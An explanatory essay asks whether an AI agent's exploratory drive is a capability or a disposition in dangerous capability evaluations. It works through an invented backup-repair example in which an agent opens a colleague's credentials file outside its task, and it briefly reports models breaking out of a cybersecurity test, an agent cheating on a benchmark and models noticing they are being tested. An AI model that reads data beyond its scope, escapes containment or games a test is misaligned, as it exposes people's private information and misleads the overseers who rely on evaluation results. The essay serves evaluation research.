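# Is Exploratory Drive a Capability or a Disposition in Dangerous Capability Evaluations?

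## What evaluators mean by exploring, capability and disposition

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do something that would enable severe harm, such as a serious cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. Developers and government institutes run these tests to decide who may use a model and with what safeguards. Many of the models they test now work as agents, which run commands, open files and call other software to finish a task. Agents also look around while they work, listing folders, reading documentation, querying services and sometimes opening files that nobody mentioned.

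Exploring means taking actions that are useful for what they reveal about the surroundings. Exploratory drive is an agent's readiness to explore when nobody has told it to. "Drive" here refers to a pattern in what the agent does, not an inner urge. Evaluators try to measure capability and disposition separately, and exploratory drive does not fit neatly into either category. A capability is what a system can do when evaluators give it every reasonable help and reason to do it. A disposition, which most of the technical literature calls a propensity, is what a system tends to do when it has several options and nobody pushes it towards one.

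### How an agent works

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers add a scaffold, also called a harness, which is software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. The model reads its instructions, writes out some reasoning and requests an action, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, called the observation, which is added to the text the model reads before choosing its next action. The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the scaffold stops it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, defines an AI agent by what this loop makes possible, which is adapting, using tools and acting on its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight.

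Exploring is valuable because the agent works in a loop. If it looks at the folder on the second step, what it finds can improve every later choice, whereas a chatbot that answers once has no later steps.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, defines useful terms for testing them. A task is a single test with set inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, including reasoning, tool calls and results. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end of the trial. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Exploring shows up in the transcript but often not in the outcome, because reading a file doesn't change the environment, so an evaluator who grades only outcomes can miss it entirely.

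Anthropic also points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and the harness together. This matters for exploring because an agent whose harness has no command for listing files will never list files, even if the same model would do so with better tools.

### "Can it?" and "would it?"

The distinction evaluators now draw between capability and propensity comes largely from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The researchers came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes, and they wanted developers to test for harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They proposed dangerous capability evaluations to measure how far a model is able to cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations to measure how far it has the propensity to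 do so.

Shevlane and colleagues gave capability more weight than propensity. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Evidence about propensity then becomes part of the case for deploying such a model anyway. They also expected that evidence to be harder to get. A capability may be hidden, but prompting or further training can reveal it, while a good disposition has to hold across a great range of settings, including ones that no tester thought of.

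The table of nine dangerous capabilities in Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 paper has no entry for exploring, but several entries include parts of it: cyber-offence includes making good decisions after gaining access to a network, situational awareness includes knowledge of one's likely surroundings, and self-proliferation includes finding ways to uncover information about oneself. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left out generally useful abilities, such as browsing the internet, though they granted that these could matter too. Skill at looking through files seems to belong with the omitted abilities.

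Their treatment of agency, or goal-directedness, is a closer precedent. They called it partly a question of capability (whether the model can pursue goals effectively) and added a question for alignment evaluations, which is whether the model is *more* goal-directed than its developer intended. Exploratory drive could be handled the same way, as one property with a different question for each kind of evaluation.

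By 2026 the distinction between capability and disposition was common, and the wording was plainer. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a subject can do from what it tends to do. They prefer "propensity" to "alignment" because it is less loaded. The word suits exploring well, because an agent may or may not have a habit such as listing a folder, and the habit is not aligned or misaligned in itself. Their battery covers 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power, but not exploring. The nearest is probably intrinsic motivation, which they note is a principle researchers already use in reinforcement learning (training by reward) to encourage exploratory behaviour.

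*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) adds that more of a capability never hurts performance, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can. An agent that never looks around will miss the cause of a fault, and one that looks everywhere will waste time and read things it shouldn't. The paper also criticizes existing tests of propensity because they often measure capability too when the test situations vary in difficulty.

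Regulators have adopted the same division. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, lists fourteen model capabilities and ten model propensities as possible sources of large-scale risk. Neither list includes exploring by name, but a curious agent could fall under either, since the first includes the abilities to operate autonomously and to use tools, and the second includes "misalignment with human intent". A further list covers affordances, which include the tools and systems that a model can reach. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar line when they discuss loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. In their account, loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity.

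High capability and bad disposition can occur separately or together. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the examples of a model that obediently helps a malicious user, which is dangerous but not misaligned, and a model that breaks rules while trying to be helpful. They occurred together in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into another company's systems.

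CSIS adds that an impressive skill counts as a dangerous capability only when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. Listing the contents of a folder doesn't do this, but finding one's way through an unfamiliar network might, since attackers start with that kind of work. Security specialists call it reconnaissance, which means gathering information about a target to identify weak points, ways in and things worth taking.

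### Three cases of exploring in one transcript

Much of the difficulty comes from using the word "exploring" for behaviour that ranges from obedience to snooping. The cases can be sorted by scope, which is the set of sources, actions and systems that a task needs or its instructions permit. Requested exploring is looking around because the instructions ask for it. Unrequested exploring within scope is looking, without being told to, in places that the task plainly calls for or the instructions allow. Exploring outside scope is exploring that the task doesn't need and the instructions don't allow.

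An invented example has all of them. An engineer tells an agent that the nightly script that copies the team's files to a backup server has stopped working, and asks it to list the contents of the project folder, find the fault and fix it. The agent lists the folder and sees the script, a configuration file and a subfolder named after a colleague, Dana. It opens the configuration file, which sets where the copies go. Next it opens a file called "credentials" in Dana's subfolder and finds her username and password for the backup server. It does nothing with them. It then corrects a misspelt folder name in the configuration file and runs the script, and the backup works.

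The engineer asked for the listing, so that step is requested exploring. Nobody mentioned the configuration file, but a script's settings are an obvious place to look for a fault, so reading them is unrequested exploring within scope. The repair did not need Dana's credentials, and no instruction permitted the agent to read them. Opening the file that contains them is therefore over-acquisition, the gathering of information beyond the scope of the task. It is also an unsanctioned action, one outside what the people running the agent intended or allowed.

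The boundary would have been less clear if the script had failed with a message that the server had rejected its password. Checking the script's own stored password would then have been ordinary repair work, and some engineers might have excused looking at Dana's file for comparison. Scope depends on the task and on what the agent had already seen when it acted, so the file's name alone is not enough to determine whether opening it was in scope.

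### The same transcript as evidence of skill and of tendency

The transcript can be read first as evidence of skill. The agent issued valid commands, picked the relevant file out of the listing and traced the failure to one misspelt word. It also found a working login in a file system it had not seen before, which is a small piece of reconnaissance. A single trial can be enough to show that an agent can do something, and this agent was able to do these things with that scaffold and those permissions. But if it had left Dana's file alone, the evaluator would have learned almost nothing about whether it could open it. Opening a readable file with "credentials" in its name also takes little skill, and by CSIS's standard it would hardly count as dangerous until the agent could do the same against real defences.

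Other details in the transcript matter when evaluators are looking for a tendency. The agent had several options, the configuration file was enough for the repair, and nobody steered the agent towards the credentials, but it opened them anyway. Designers of propensity tests create this situation on purpose. Every task in *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether agents use forbidden tools, offers an acceptable tool and an unacceptable one that would both complete the task, so ability cannot explain the choice between them. The backup task has roughly that structure, but it was run only once. One trial may prove that an agent can do something, but a tendency is a rate, and measuring it takes many trials. Models vary from run to run, so an agent that opens Dana's file in one trial out of two hundred can leave exactly the same transcript as an agent that opens it in nearly all of them.

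Capability and disposition can be hard to separate. CeSIA's *Evaluated Properties*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, uses truthfulness as an example. A model gives true answers when it knows the facts and reports them honestly, so it may give more true answers because it knows more, without being more honest. Similarly, an agent that opens more files than its predecessor may be more inclined to explore, or just better at using the file commands. Disposition can also hide capability. CeSIA cites a run on RE-Bench, a test of skill at AI research, in which an agent cheated instead of solving the task, so the run did not show whether the agent had the skill.

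The credentials step also has more ordinary possible explanations. The agent may have guessed that a password problem caused the failure, which would be a reasonable hypothesis. Or it may not have understood that the subfolder belonged to someone else, which would be closer to a missing capability than to a bad disposition. Someone also left the file readable, which is a fact about the environment. Distinguishing between these explanations takes formal criteria and further trials with the details changed.

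Whether evaluators class exploring as a capability or a disposition determines how they test it. An evaluator who treats it as a capability will use elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance with prompts, tools, extra computing or training, while one who treats it as a disposition will mostly leave the agent alone and count how often it explores. The classification also determines whether the result bears on a capability threshold, which is a level, set in a developer's safety framework or in a rule, at which further safeguards become due. Finally, it determines what the developer can argue in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The developer might argue that the agent cannot find the credentials, or that it can find them but very rarely opens them.

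The distinction is less clear in practice. CeSIA says that tests of dangerous capabilities usually look for an upper bound, while tests of propensity look at default behaviour. But the European Commission defines elicitation as technical work to enhance a model's capabilities *or* its propensities, to measure the full range of either. Under that definition, an evaluator could coax the backup agent towards opening Dana's file and still call the result a measurement of propensity. The result would show how strong the tendency can get, but not how often the agent opens the file on an ordinary night.

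## Tests that separate a capability from a disposition

Philosophers, psychologists and AI evaluators distinguish capabilities from dispositions in four ways. They consider what happens when the agent tries, whether the test calls for its best or its usual performance, how the evaluator sorts the transcripts, or whether an agent can have too much of the property. Skill at exploring on request is a capability by all four criteria, but the results differ for an agent that explores without being told to when the task plainly calls for it.

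A variation on the backup example, with invented numbers, gives all four the same data. The engineer no longer asks for a listing of the folder and says only that the nightly script has stopped working and needs fixing. In 100 trials, the agent opens the configuration file in 60 and repairs the fault in 57 of those. In the other 40, it edits the script by guesswork and fails. It opens Dana's credentials file in 8 of the 100 trials. The engineer then runs another 100 trials with one added sentence telling the agent to read the script's supporting files before editing anything. This time the agent opens the configuration file in 99 trials and repairs the fault in 94.

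### Success when the agent tries

An old idea in the philosophy of action is that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt this idea to language models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They say a model has a capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks and use it in a sense that doesn't require a model to have a will or intentions.

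In the full definition, the evaluator decides what counts as a test case and as success, and chooses background conditions, including the wording of the prompt, the method for sampling words from the model's output probabilities, and the scaffold. The model can do X if, under at least one set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X across the test cases whenever the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at doing X.

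Harding and Sharadin change the input to find out what an output was directed at. Suppose a model answers 57 when someone asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will still output 57 after the change to 24, which shows that it wasn't adding even when its answer was correct. An output can also be directed at adding and still be wrong, so trying to add is different from succeeding. In a full evaluation, the evaluator runs many cases under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and checks how reliably the rest succeed.

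Discarding non-attempts protects against success by coincidence. Harding and Sharadin give the example of BERT, an early language model that scored well on a test of logical inference largely by using shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Similarly, an agent that lists all the files at the start of every task as a fixed routine will often find the one that matters. The evaluator can check for this by stating the cause of the fault in the instructions. An agent that was looking for the cause then has less reason to search, while an agent following a fixed routine will list the files anyway.

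Now let X be exploring itself, meaning finding and opening the file that explains the fault. The agent opened it in 99 out of 100 trials when told to look, so it has the capability. The 40 trials in which it didn't look were not attempts at exploring, so the evaluator excludes them. Exploratory drive is then the share of trials in which the agent tried, which was 60 out of 100. Harding and Sharadin think it makes sense to measure and report this propensity to try where people care how often a model will do something in practice. On this reading, skill at exploring is a capability and exploratory drive is a disposition.

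The result is less clear if X is the repair, because the evaluator must decide whether looking is part of trying to repair. The evaluator could count the 40 blind edits as failed attempts, since the agent was plainly working on the script. Looking is then part of the skill, and the success rate is 57%. Alternatively, the evaluator could apply the test of changed inputs strictly. An agent that never opens the configuration file would make the same edits if the file contained a different misspelling, so its edits are not directed at this fault. The evaluator would then exclude those 40 trials, and the success rate would be 95% (57 of 60).

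The definition doesn't settle which of these is right. Harding and Sharadin developed their behavioural test for models that turn text into text, and they left open how to test for trying in systems that contain a language model as one module, such as agents. They warn against claiming that a model has an ability when it tries in only a narrow range of cases. That warning would apply more strongly to an agent that looked in 6 out of 100 trials and succeeded in all 6.

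The extra sentence in the engineer's instructions raises the same difficulty. Harding and Sharadin distinguish prompts that make a model more likely to try, as worked examples can, from prompts that make it more likely to succeed when it tries, as a request for step-by-step reasoning does. Telling the agent to read the supporting files makes it try to explore more often. But if the blind edits were attempts at repair, the same sentence also makes its repairs more likely to succeed.

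A well-known objection to conditional accounts of ability concerns agents that cannot try. The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Roderick Chisholm raised it in the 1960s, and Kittle's *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (2023) offers a new explanation of why it is so powerful. Harding and Sharadin discuss a version for AI, in which safety training works so well that no prompt can get a model to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. A model that no prompt could get to open a file outside scope would pose the same problem.

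Harding and Sharadin, borrowing from earlier philosophical work, respond by requiring that the model have some *practically available* action that would lead to X if the model tried it. They suggest measuring availability by how probable the model's outputs make the action. This deals with the objection, but it makes a tendency part of the definition of a capability. If an agent is extremely unlikely to issue any command that opens a file outside scope, then under the amended definition that low propensity is a reason to say the agent *can't* open the file.

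### Best performance and usual performance

Psychologists faced the same problem when they began testing people for jobs and in clinics. The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) describes the psychologist Lee Cronbach's mid-twentieth-century distinction between tests of maximal performance and measures of typical behaviour. In tests of maximal performance, such as intelligence tests, people solve problems as well as they can, and the problems almost always have correct answers. In measures of typical behaviour, such as personality questionnaires, people describe what they would commonly do. These questions rarely have correct answers, although an employer may prefer some answers to others.

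The difference lies in the testing situation. People perform closest to their usual level when they are barely aware of being assessed and nobody has told them to do their best. By this criterion, the engineer's batch of trials with the extra sentence comes closer to a maximal test of exploring, while the other batch records typical behaviour. The agent opened the configuration file 99 times with the extra sentence and 60 times without it. A lack of skill cannot explain the gap of 39 trials, because adding one sentence was enough to close it.

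Maximal testing depends on effort, so clinicians check for it. The Institute of Medicine describes performance validity measures, short tests placed among the others to show whether the person is trying hard enough to do well. If someone fails a validity test, their low score on a memory test doesn't show that they have a poor memory. An evaluator can similarly read the transcripts of an agent's failures to check whether it explored at all. Harding and Sharadin discard non-attempts for the same purpose.

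Cronbach's distinction is harder to apply when the behaviour is a means to an end. The engineer's first instruction didn't mention looking, so those trials show the agent's typical behaviour in exploring. But the instruction did set a goal, and a grader scored whether the agent reached it, so the same trials are close to a maximal test of *repairing*. Most agent benchmarks likewise set a goal, let the agent choose its steps and report a success rate, so an agent's usual readiness to look affects a score that readers take to be its best. Clinical psychology has a partial precedent in measures of adaptive functioning, which assess how well someone copes with everyday demands. The Institute of Medicine places these between the two kinds of test because they often have components of both.

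An AI model may also recognise that it is probably being tested, which evaluators call evaluation awareness. This may do little harm to a test of maximal performance, and could even help, but a measure of typical behaviour depends partly on the model not thinking it is being tested.

### How the evaluator sorts the transcripts

Another way to draw the line depends on what the evaluator counts, regardless of effort or instructions. Any evaluation sorts behaviour into groups and reports how often the agent's behaviour falls into each. It measures a capability if the groups are defined only by how well the agent did, such as whether it solved the task or how long it took, and a propensity if any defining feature concerns something else. Propensity in this sense means the priority of one group over another in the agent's behaviour, and implies nothing about motives.

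The engineer could count how many of the first 100 transcripts show the agent finding the misspelt folder name. That count, at least 57, would measure capability. Counting how many of the same transcripts show the agent opening a file in a colleague's subfolder would give 8. This would measure propensity, because who owns a file has nothing to do with skill. The engineer would need little more than the outcome of each run for the first count, but would need the full transcripts and a record of who owned each file for the second.

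Whether the agent listed the folder before its first edit is harder to classify. Two people could count the same transcripts, get the same number, and still disagree about what kind of feature it is. Someone who sees it as good technique, like checking the mirrors in a driving test, will call it a capability feature, while someone who sees it as a working style will call it a propensity feature.

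This criterion therefore classifies the evaluation rather than the behaviour. This usefully explains how one set of trials can yield both kinds of measurement. However, a developer could describe a high rate of unrequested searching as resourcefulness in one document and as a behavioural tendency in another, and the criterion alone would not show that either description was wrong.

Greater skill alone can make an agent open more files. An evaluator who compares how often two agents open Dana's file would therefore have to make the file equally easy for both to find, for example by showing its name in the first output each agent receives.

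### The shape of the response curve

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues put into mathematical form their point that an agent can have too much of a propensity but not of a capability. In their model a propensity has an ideal band, with failure on either side. For capabilities they use a standard curve from item response theory, the branch of test design that models the chance that a given test-taker succeeds on a given item:

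P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the test-taker's level of the capability, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is the slope, which is always positive. The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. When θ equals b, the chance of success is one half. As θ grows, the chance always rises, approaching 1.

For a propensity, each item has a lower limit L and an upper limit U in place of a single difficulty. The chance of success is the product of one logistic curve that rises around L and another that falls around U, which gives the model the name "bilogistic":

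P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ))

If A is 1, the curve peaks too low. For a band from −1 to 2 with a slope of 1, a model exactly in the middle would succeed only 67% of the time, and a narrower band would lower this further. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues show why this would be wrong with a choice between two pots of money. If a red pot holds $100 and a blue pot holds $101, even a slight bias toward red leads a model to the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds $200, a model with a much stronger bias can still choose correctly. The first choice has the narrower band, but a model with no bias toward red should get both right every time.

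They therefore normalise the curve. With r as half the width of the band, they replace the slope a with a′ and set A so that the peak is exactly 1:

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

The first adjustment makes the sides steeper when the band is narrow and has almost no effect when the band is wide. The chance of success at either limit of the band stays near one half, and for a slope of 1 it is always between 0.50 and 0.57.

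For the band from −1 to 2, r is 1.5, a′ is about 1.95 and A is about 1.11. The table shows the resulting chance of success at five levels of the propensity. The last column shows the ordinary logistic curve with difficulty −1 and slope 1.

| Level θ | Band from −1 to 2 | No upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| −1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.98 |

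The last column shows the bilogistic curve as its upper limit, U, goes to infinity. As U grows, so does r, so e^(1/r) approaches 1 and a′ approaches a. A and the falling curve also approach 1, which leaves σ(a(θ − L)), the capability curve with difficulty L. In this model, then, a capability is a special case of a propensity, one that you cannot have too much of.

For exploration, θ would be the agent's readiness to look around. In the backup task, an agent at −2 rarely opens the configuration file and usually fails. Whether an agent at 3 also fails depends on the grading and the step limit. If the grader scores only the repair and steps are unlimited, reading Dana's credentials carries no penalty, so the task has no upper limit on θ and readiness to explore behaves like a capability. If reading outside scope counts as failure, or the agent has few steps, the task has an upper limit and readiness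 behaves like a propensity. Skill at exploring, such as picking the relevant file out of a long listing, has no upper limit in either case.

If the engineer judged that upper limit to be 3 instead of 2, the chance of success for an agent at 3 would rise from 14% to 54%. Rubrics do not fix such limits very precisely. When Romero and colleagues built their battery, they had one language model write test items for a given band and another judge the band from the finished item. The judged band matched the intended one exactly on 30.5% of items and was within one level at both ends on 83.2%.

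Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested their model on a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of pronouncing on things one doesn't know). They did not test exploration. For each propensity they wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that a lack of capability would seldom cause a wrong answer. They put the questions to twelve language models under instructions ranging from a strong bias in one direction (−3) to a strong bias in the other (+3), and also with no such instruction. They then estimated each model's θ from its pattern of right and wrong answers. In most cases the estimates followed the instructions closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more. Exceptions included GPT-4o's introversion, where the correlation was 0.60.

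They also checked whether propensities help predict success on other tasks. They trained a classifier to predict which of 360 reading questions a model would get right, half of which had no answer in the text supplied. One version used each question's demands on 18 capabilities, and others added its demands on propensities. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For models without an induced bias, the average score rose from 0.673 with capabilities alone to 0.693 with all four propensities added. On six existing benchmarks, adding propensities improved predictions by 0.019 for a benchmark the classifier had not seen, and by a statistically insignificant 0.0015 for benchmarks it had seen.

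Romero-Alvarado and colleagues conclude that capabilities and propensities together predict better than either alone. Their comparisons with capabilities alone support this, though the gains are small. All the models were answering questions rather than acting in a loop. The researchers expect propensities to matter more for agents and long tasks, which they left for later work.

The battery that Romero and colleagues released in October 2026 doesn't fill the gap. Besides intrinsic motivation, its closest entries are openness to new experiences and stimulation, the value that people place on novelty and excitement. Neither is the same as gathering information for a task. Romero and colleagues name curiosity as a candidate for a future version and want researchers to study it in agents, taking into account what the agents' surroundings let them do. They also warn that a proposed addition may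 "end up being a capability instead".

Test items for exploring would need a different format from the battery's, because each of its 8,376 items penalises either too much of a propensity or too little, but not both. The backup task penalises both too much exploring and too little if the grader objects to reading Dana's file.

### The objection that abilities are dispositions

Some philosophers would reject the contrast that all these criteria are meant to draw. The "new dispositionalists", among them Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara, hold that an ability is a kind of disposition. A vase is fragile because it would break if someone struck it, even if nobody ever does. Similarly, a pianist is disposed to play when she tries to, and keeps that disposition while asleep. If they are right, exploring cannot be a capability without also being a disposition.

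The view explains some cases well. A vase in thick bubble wrap is still fragile, but the wrapping *masks* its fragility. Harding and Sharadin apply this to a model behind a perfect content filter. The model keeps its general ability to produce harmful text but lacks that ability in the filtered deployment. Similarly, a harness with no command for listing files masks a model's skill at exploring.

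What survives of the contrast is a difference in what sets the disposition off. For a capability the trigger is trying. Skill at exploring is a disposition to find things when one tries to find them. For a propensity the trigger is an ordinary situation with several courses open, and exploratory drive is a disposition to start looking in such a situation. These are separate quantities, and an evaluator can multiply them:

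P(finds the file) = P(looks) × P(finds the file, given that it looks)

An agent that looks for a file in 60% of trials and finds it in 95% of those succeeds in 57% of all trials. So does an agent that always looks but finds the file 57% of the time. A one-sentence instruction to look might raise the first agent's success rate to nearly 95%, but it would not help the second. Evaluators can make this distinction without settling what an ability is. Harding and Sharadin similarly use parts of the philosophical accounts of ability without waiting for a consensus on which is correct.

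### Where the criteria disagree about exploring

The table applies each criterion to skill at exploring on request, to unrequested exploring within scope and to exploring outside scope.

| Criterion | Skill on request | Unrequested, within scope | Outside scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success when trying | Capability | Disposition if X is exploring; possibly part of the capability if X is the task | Disposition |
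| Best or usual performance | Capability | Disposition | Disposition |
| Sorting of transcripts | Capability, if sorted by what the agent found | Depends on whether looking first counts as technique | Disposition, if sorted by permission or need |
| Shape of the curve | Capability | Behaves like a capability until extra looking has a cost | Disposition, if the grader penalises it |

The dispute is over the middle column. One argument for treating exploration as a capability is that a competent engineer reads the settings before editing a script, and people would consider an engineer who didn't less competent, not just less curious. But the number of repairs rose from 57 to 94 with the extra sentence in the instructions, which contained no information about file systems or configuration files. That suggests exploration is a disposition.

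Both observations are correct, but they lead to different figures for the agent's ability to repair the script. The agent repaired it in 57% of all trials, in 95% of the trials in which it looked, and in 94% when it was told to look. The higher figures are the relevant ones for a dangerous capability evaluation, because a malicious user could add the same instruction in a few seconds. The 57% figure is better for predicting how often the backup will be working again by morning, but it combines the agent's tendency to look with its skill at repair, and readers can't separate the two if an evaluator reports only that figure.

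## Why a skilled agent explores without being told

In the backup example, the agent opened the configuration file in 60 of 100 trials, although nobody had told it to look. The file helps with the repair, and an agent trying to finish a task has a reason to look for whatever helps, even if it isn't curious. Decision theory can quantify how strong that reason is.

### What reading a file is worth

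The value of information is the expected improvement in an agent's later decisions from learning something, before subtracting the cost of learning it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, a paper in decision analysis, traces the idea to work by Schlaifer, Raiffa and Howard between 1959 and 1967. This value can be measured as a rise in expected utility (the average worth of the outcome) or as the most a decision maker should pay for the information. The two measures are guaranteed to rank sources of information the same way across different decisions only if the decision maker is neutral about risk, as the agent below is.

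Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to language-model agents that must decide whether to ask the user a question. If b stands for the agent's current beliefs, the value of acting now is the expected utility of its best available action:

V(b) = max over actions a of EU(a | b)

A question q has several possible answers y, and each would leave the agent with revised beliefs b_y. The value of asking is the average value of acting after the answer, minus the value of acting now:

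VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) · V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent subtracts the downside of asking from each question's value. It then asks the question with the highest net value, or acts without asking if none is above zero. The same rule applies to reading a file, where the file's contents are the answer.

Suppose the backup script has failed and the agent sees two possible causes, a wrong folder name (60% likely) and a wrong server address (40%). It has time to repair only one of them before the nightly run. Success is worth 1 and failure 0, so guessing is worth 0.60. The configuration file would point to the true cause 90% of the time, whichever it is. It would point to the folder name in 58% of cases, and the agent would then be right 93% of the time. In the other 42% it would point to the address, and the agent would be right 86% of the time. Reading therefore raises the overall chance of success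 to 0.90:

0.58 × 0.93 + 0.42 × 0.86 ≈ 0.90

The value of information is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. If we subtract 0.02 for the time and computing that reading takes, the net value is 0.28, so the agent reads the file.

Now suppose the agent had started out 95% sure that the folder name was at fault. Even if the file pointed to the address instead, the folder name would still be the more likely cause, at 68%. The agent would make the same repair whatever it read, so reading the file would waste 0.02.

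### When the useful file is out of scope

The calculation changes if the file lies outside the scope of the task. Let s be the weight the agent gives to that boundary, in the same units as success. The agent reads the file only if

0.90 − 0.60 − 0.02 − s > 0

which means only if s is below 0.28. An agent with an s of 0.1 opens the file, and an agent with an s of 0.5 leaves it alone.

In this illustration, s represents the agent's disposition, measured by how much success it will give up to stay in scope. The gain of 0.30 depends on skill, both in using the file and in estimating beforehand how much it will help. A weaker agent might know that reading the file would raise its chance of success only to 0.75. Its gain would be 0.15, and it would open the file only if s were below 0.13. If both agents give the boundary the same weight, with an s of 0.2, only the stronger one crosses it.

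Over many tasks, the difference shows up in how often each agent leaves scope. Suppose the gain from out-of-scope files is spread evenly between 0 and 0.3 for the weaker agent and between 0 and 0.5 for the stronger one. If both have an s of 0.2 and a reading cost of 0.02, each leaves scope whenever the gain exceeds 0.22, which is 27% of tasks for the weaker agent and 56% for the stronger one. An evaluator who only counted these cases would conclude that the stronger agent had about twice the tendency to leave scope. To estimate s, the evaluator would have to vary how much the file helps and find the gain at which each agent starts to open it.

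Skill can also reduce crossings. An agent that guesses correctly 85% of the time without the file and succeeds 95% of the time with it gains only 0.10, and will cross only if s is below 0.08. In this model, better agents cross more often only when skill raises their success rate with the file more than their success rate without it. Whether it usually does is an empirical question.

Whether the agent stays out also depends on the stakes. In their tests, Dong and colleagues assigned a value of 10 to a correct medical diagnosis and 1 to correctly guessing an animal. If the backup were worth 10, the same file would be worth 3.00, and an s of 0.5 would no longer keep the agent out. An agent that treats the boundary as a penalty to weigh against the benefit will cross it once the task is important enough. An agent that treats scope as a rule would not make the comparison, which amounts to an infinite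 s.

### How well agents judge the gain

Real agents may not make this calculation. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested how closely a small language model, Qwen3-8B, followed the ideal policy. In their simplest task, one of three boxes holds a prize. The agent can check a box, which multiplies its eventual reward by a discount γ, or commit to one. The ideal policy is to commit to a box once its chance of holding the prize exceeds γ, and otherwise to check the most likely box.

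On 100 problems, Qwen3-8B followed this policy 94% of the time when the prompt gave the odds for each box and 23% of the time when it didn't. Part of that gap was unavoidable, because no agent can apply the policy reliably without the odds. But the same model followed the policy only 20% of the time when it had the odds and could not reason step by step before acting, which is a more informative comparison. Judging whether a look is worthwhile is therefore a skill that even a small model can have.

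Estimating the odds is harder. In another task, the model could answer a factual question from memory or accept a penalty to look it up first. Looking up is worthwhile if γ times the chance of a correct answer afterwards is at least the chance of a correct answer now. With the backup agent's figures of 0.90 and 0.60, that means any γ of about 0.67 or more. But Qwen3-8B was poor at judging whether it could answer correctly from memory. The average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1, which a statistical correction cut to 0.029. With reasoning switched off, it looked up 97.7% of the questions. With reasoning on, it looked up 61.4% but adapted only weakly to the size of the penalty. Adding the corrected confidence to the prompt raised its average reward slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293.

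Ding and colleagues also had the model write code to load data files whose format it didn't know, though the file names held clues. It could test a feature of the format first or simply run its code, and each carried a penalty. After reinforcement learning on this task, the agent answered correctly 99.7% of the time, and it tested first on every problem, even when running the code carried the smaller penalty. An agent like this explores without being told and almost always succeeds, but it explores out of habit. In the backup task, it might read the configuration file even when the contents could not change its repair, and the same habit could take it outside scope for no gain.

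Larger models also judge the gain poorly. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) gave four frontier models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, with important facts missing. Their first plans were unworkable on 58–98% of the tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts. The models could ask for the missing facts, but their questions followed the value of information only weakly. They uncovered facts that changed the best plan 39–52% of the time, and similarly worded facts that made no difference 32–41% of the time.

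### Exploring for its own sake

An agent could also look for information it has no use for, though many theories of decision making rule this out. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* gives the example of a clairvoyant who charges $100 to reveal whether stock prices will rise or fall. Under these theories, an investor should pay only if using the answer would bring in more than $100.

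Some animals, however, give up food for information they can't use. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which an animal chooses between two options, each followed by a delay and then by food or nothing. One option immediately signals which outcome is coming, but the animal can't do anything with this knowledge. Pigeons and starlings prefer that option even when it yields only a fifth as much food on average. They may find it rewarding to have their uncertainty resolved. Alternatively, the signal for food may have become attractive through its association with food, which would explain why pigeons don't seek signals that appear only when no food is coming. A strong preference for useless information is therefore not conclusive evidence of curiosity, even when the animal gets less food as a result.

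In artificial agents, engineers have built such a preference deliberately. Reinforcement learning works poorly when rewards are rare, for example when a robot earns something only on reaching the exit of a maze. One solution is to add a reward for exploring, which Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write as

r = r_e + β · r_i

Here r_e is the reward from the task, r_i is an intrinsic reward the agent generates for itself, and β is the weight on r_i. For such an agent, exploratory drive is a term in the training objective, and an engineer can turn it up or down by changing β.

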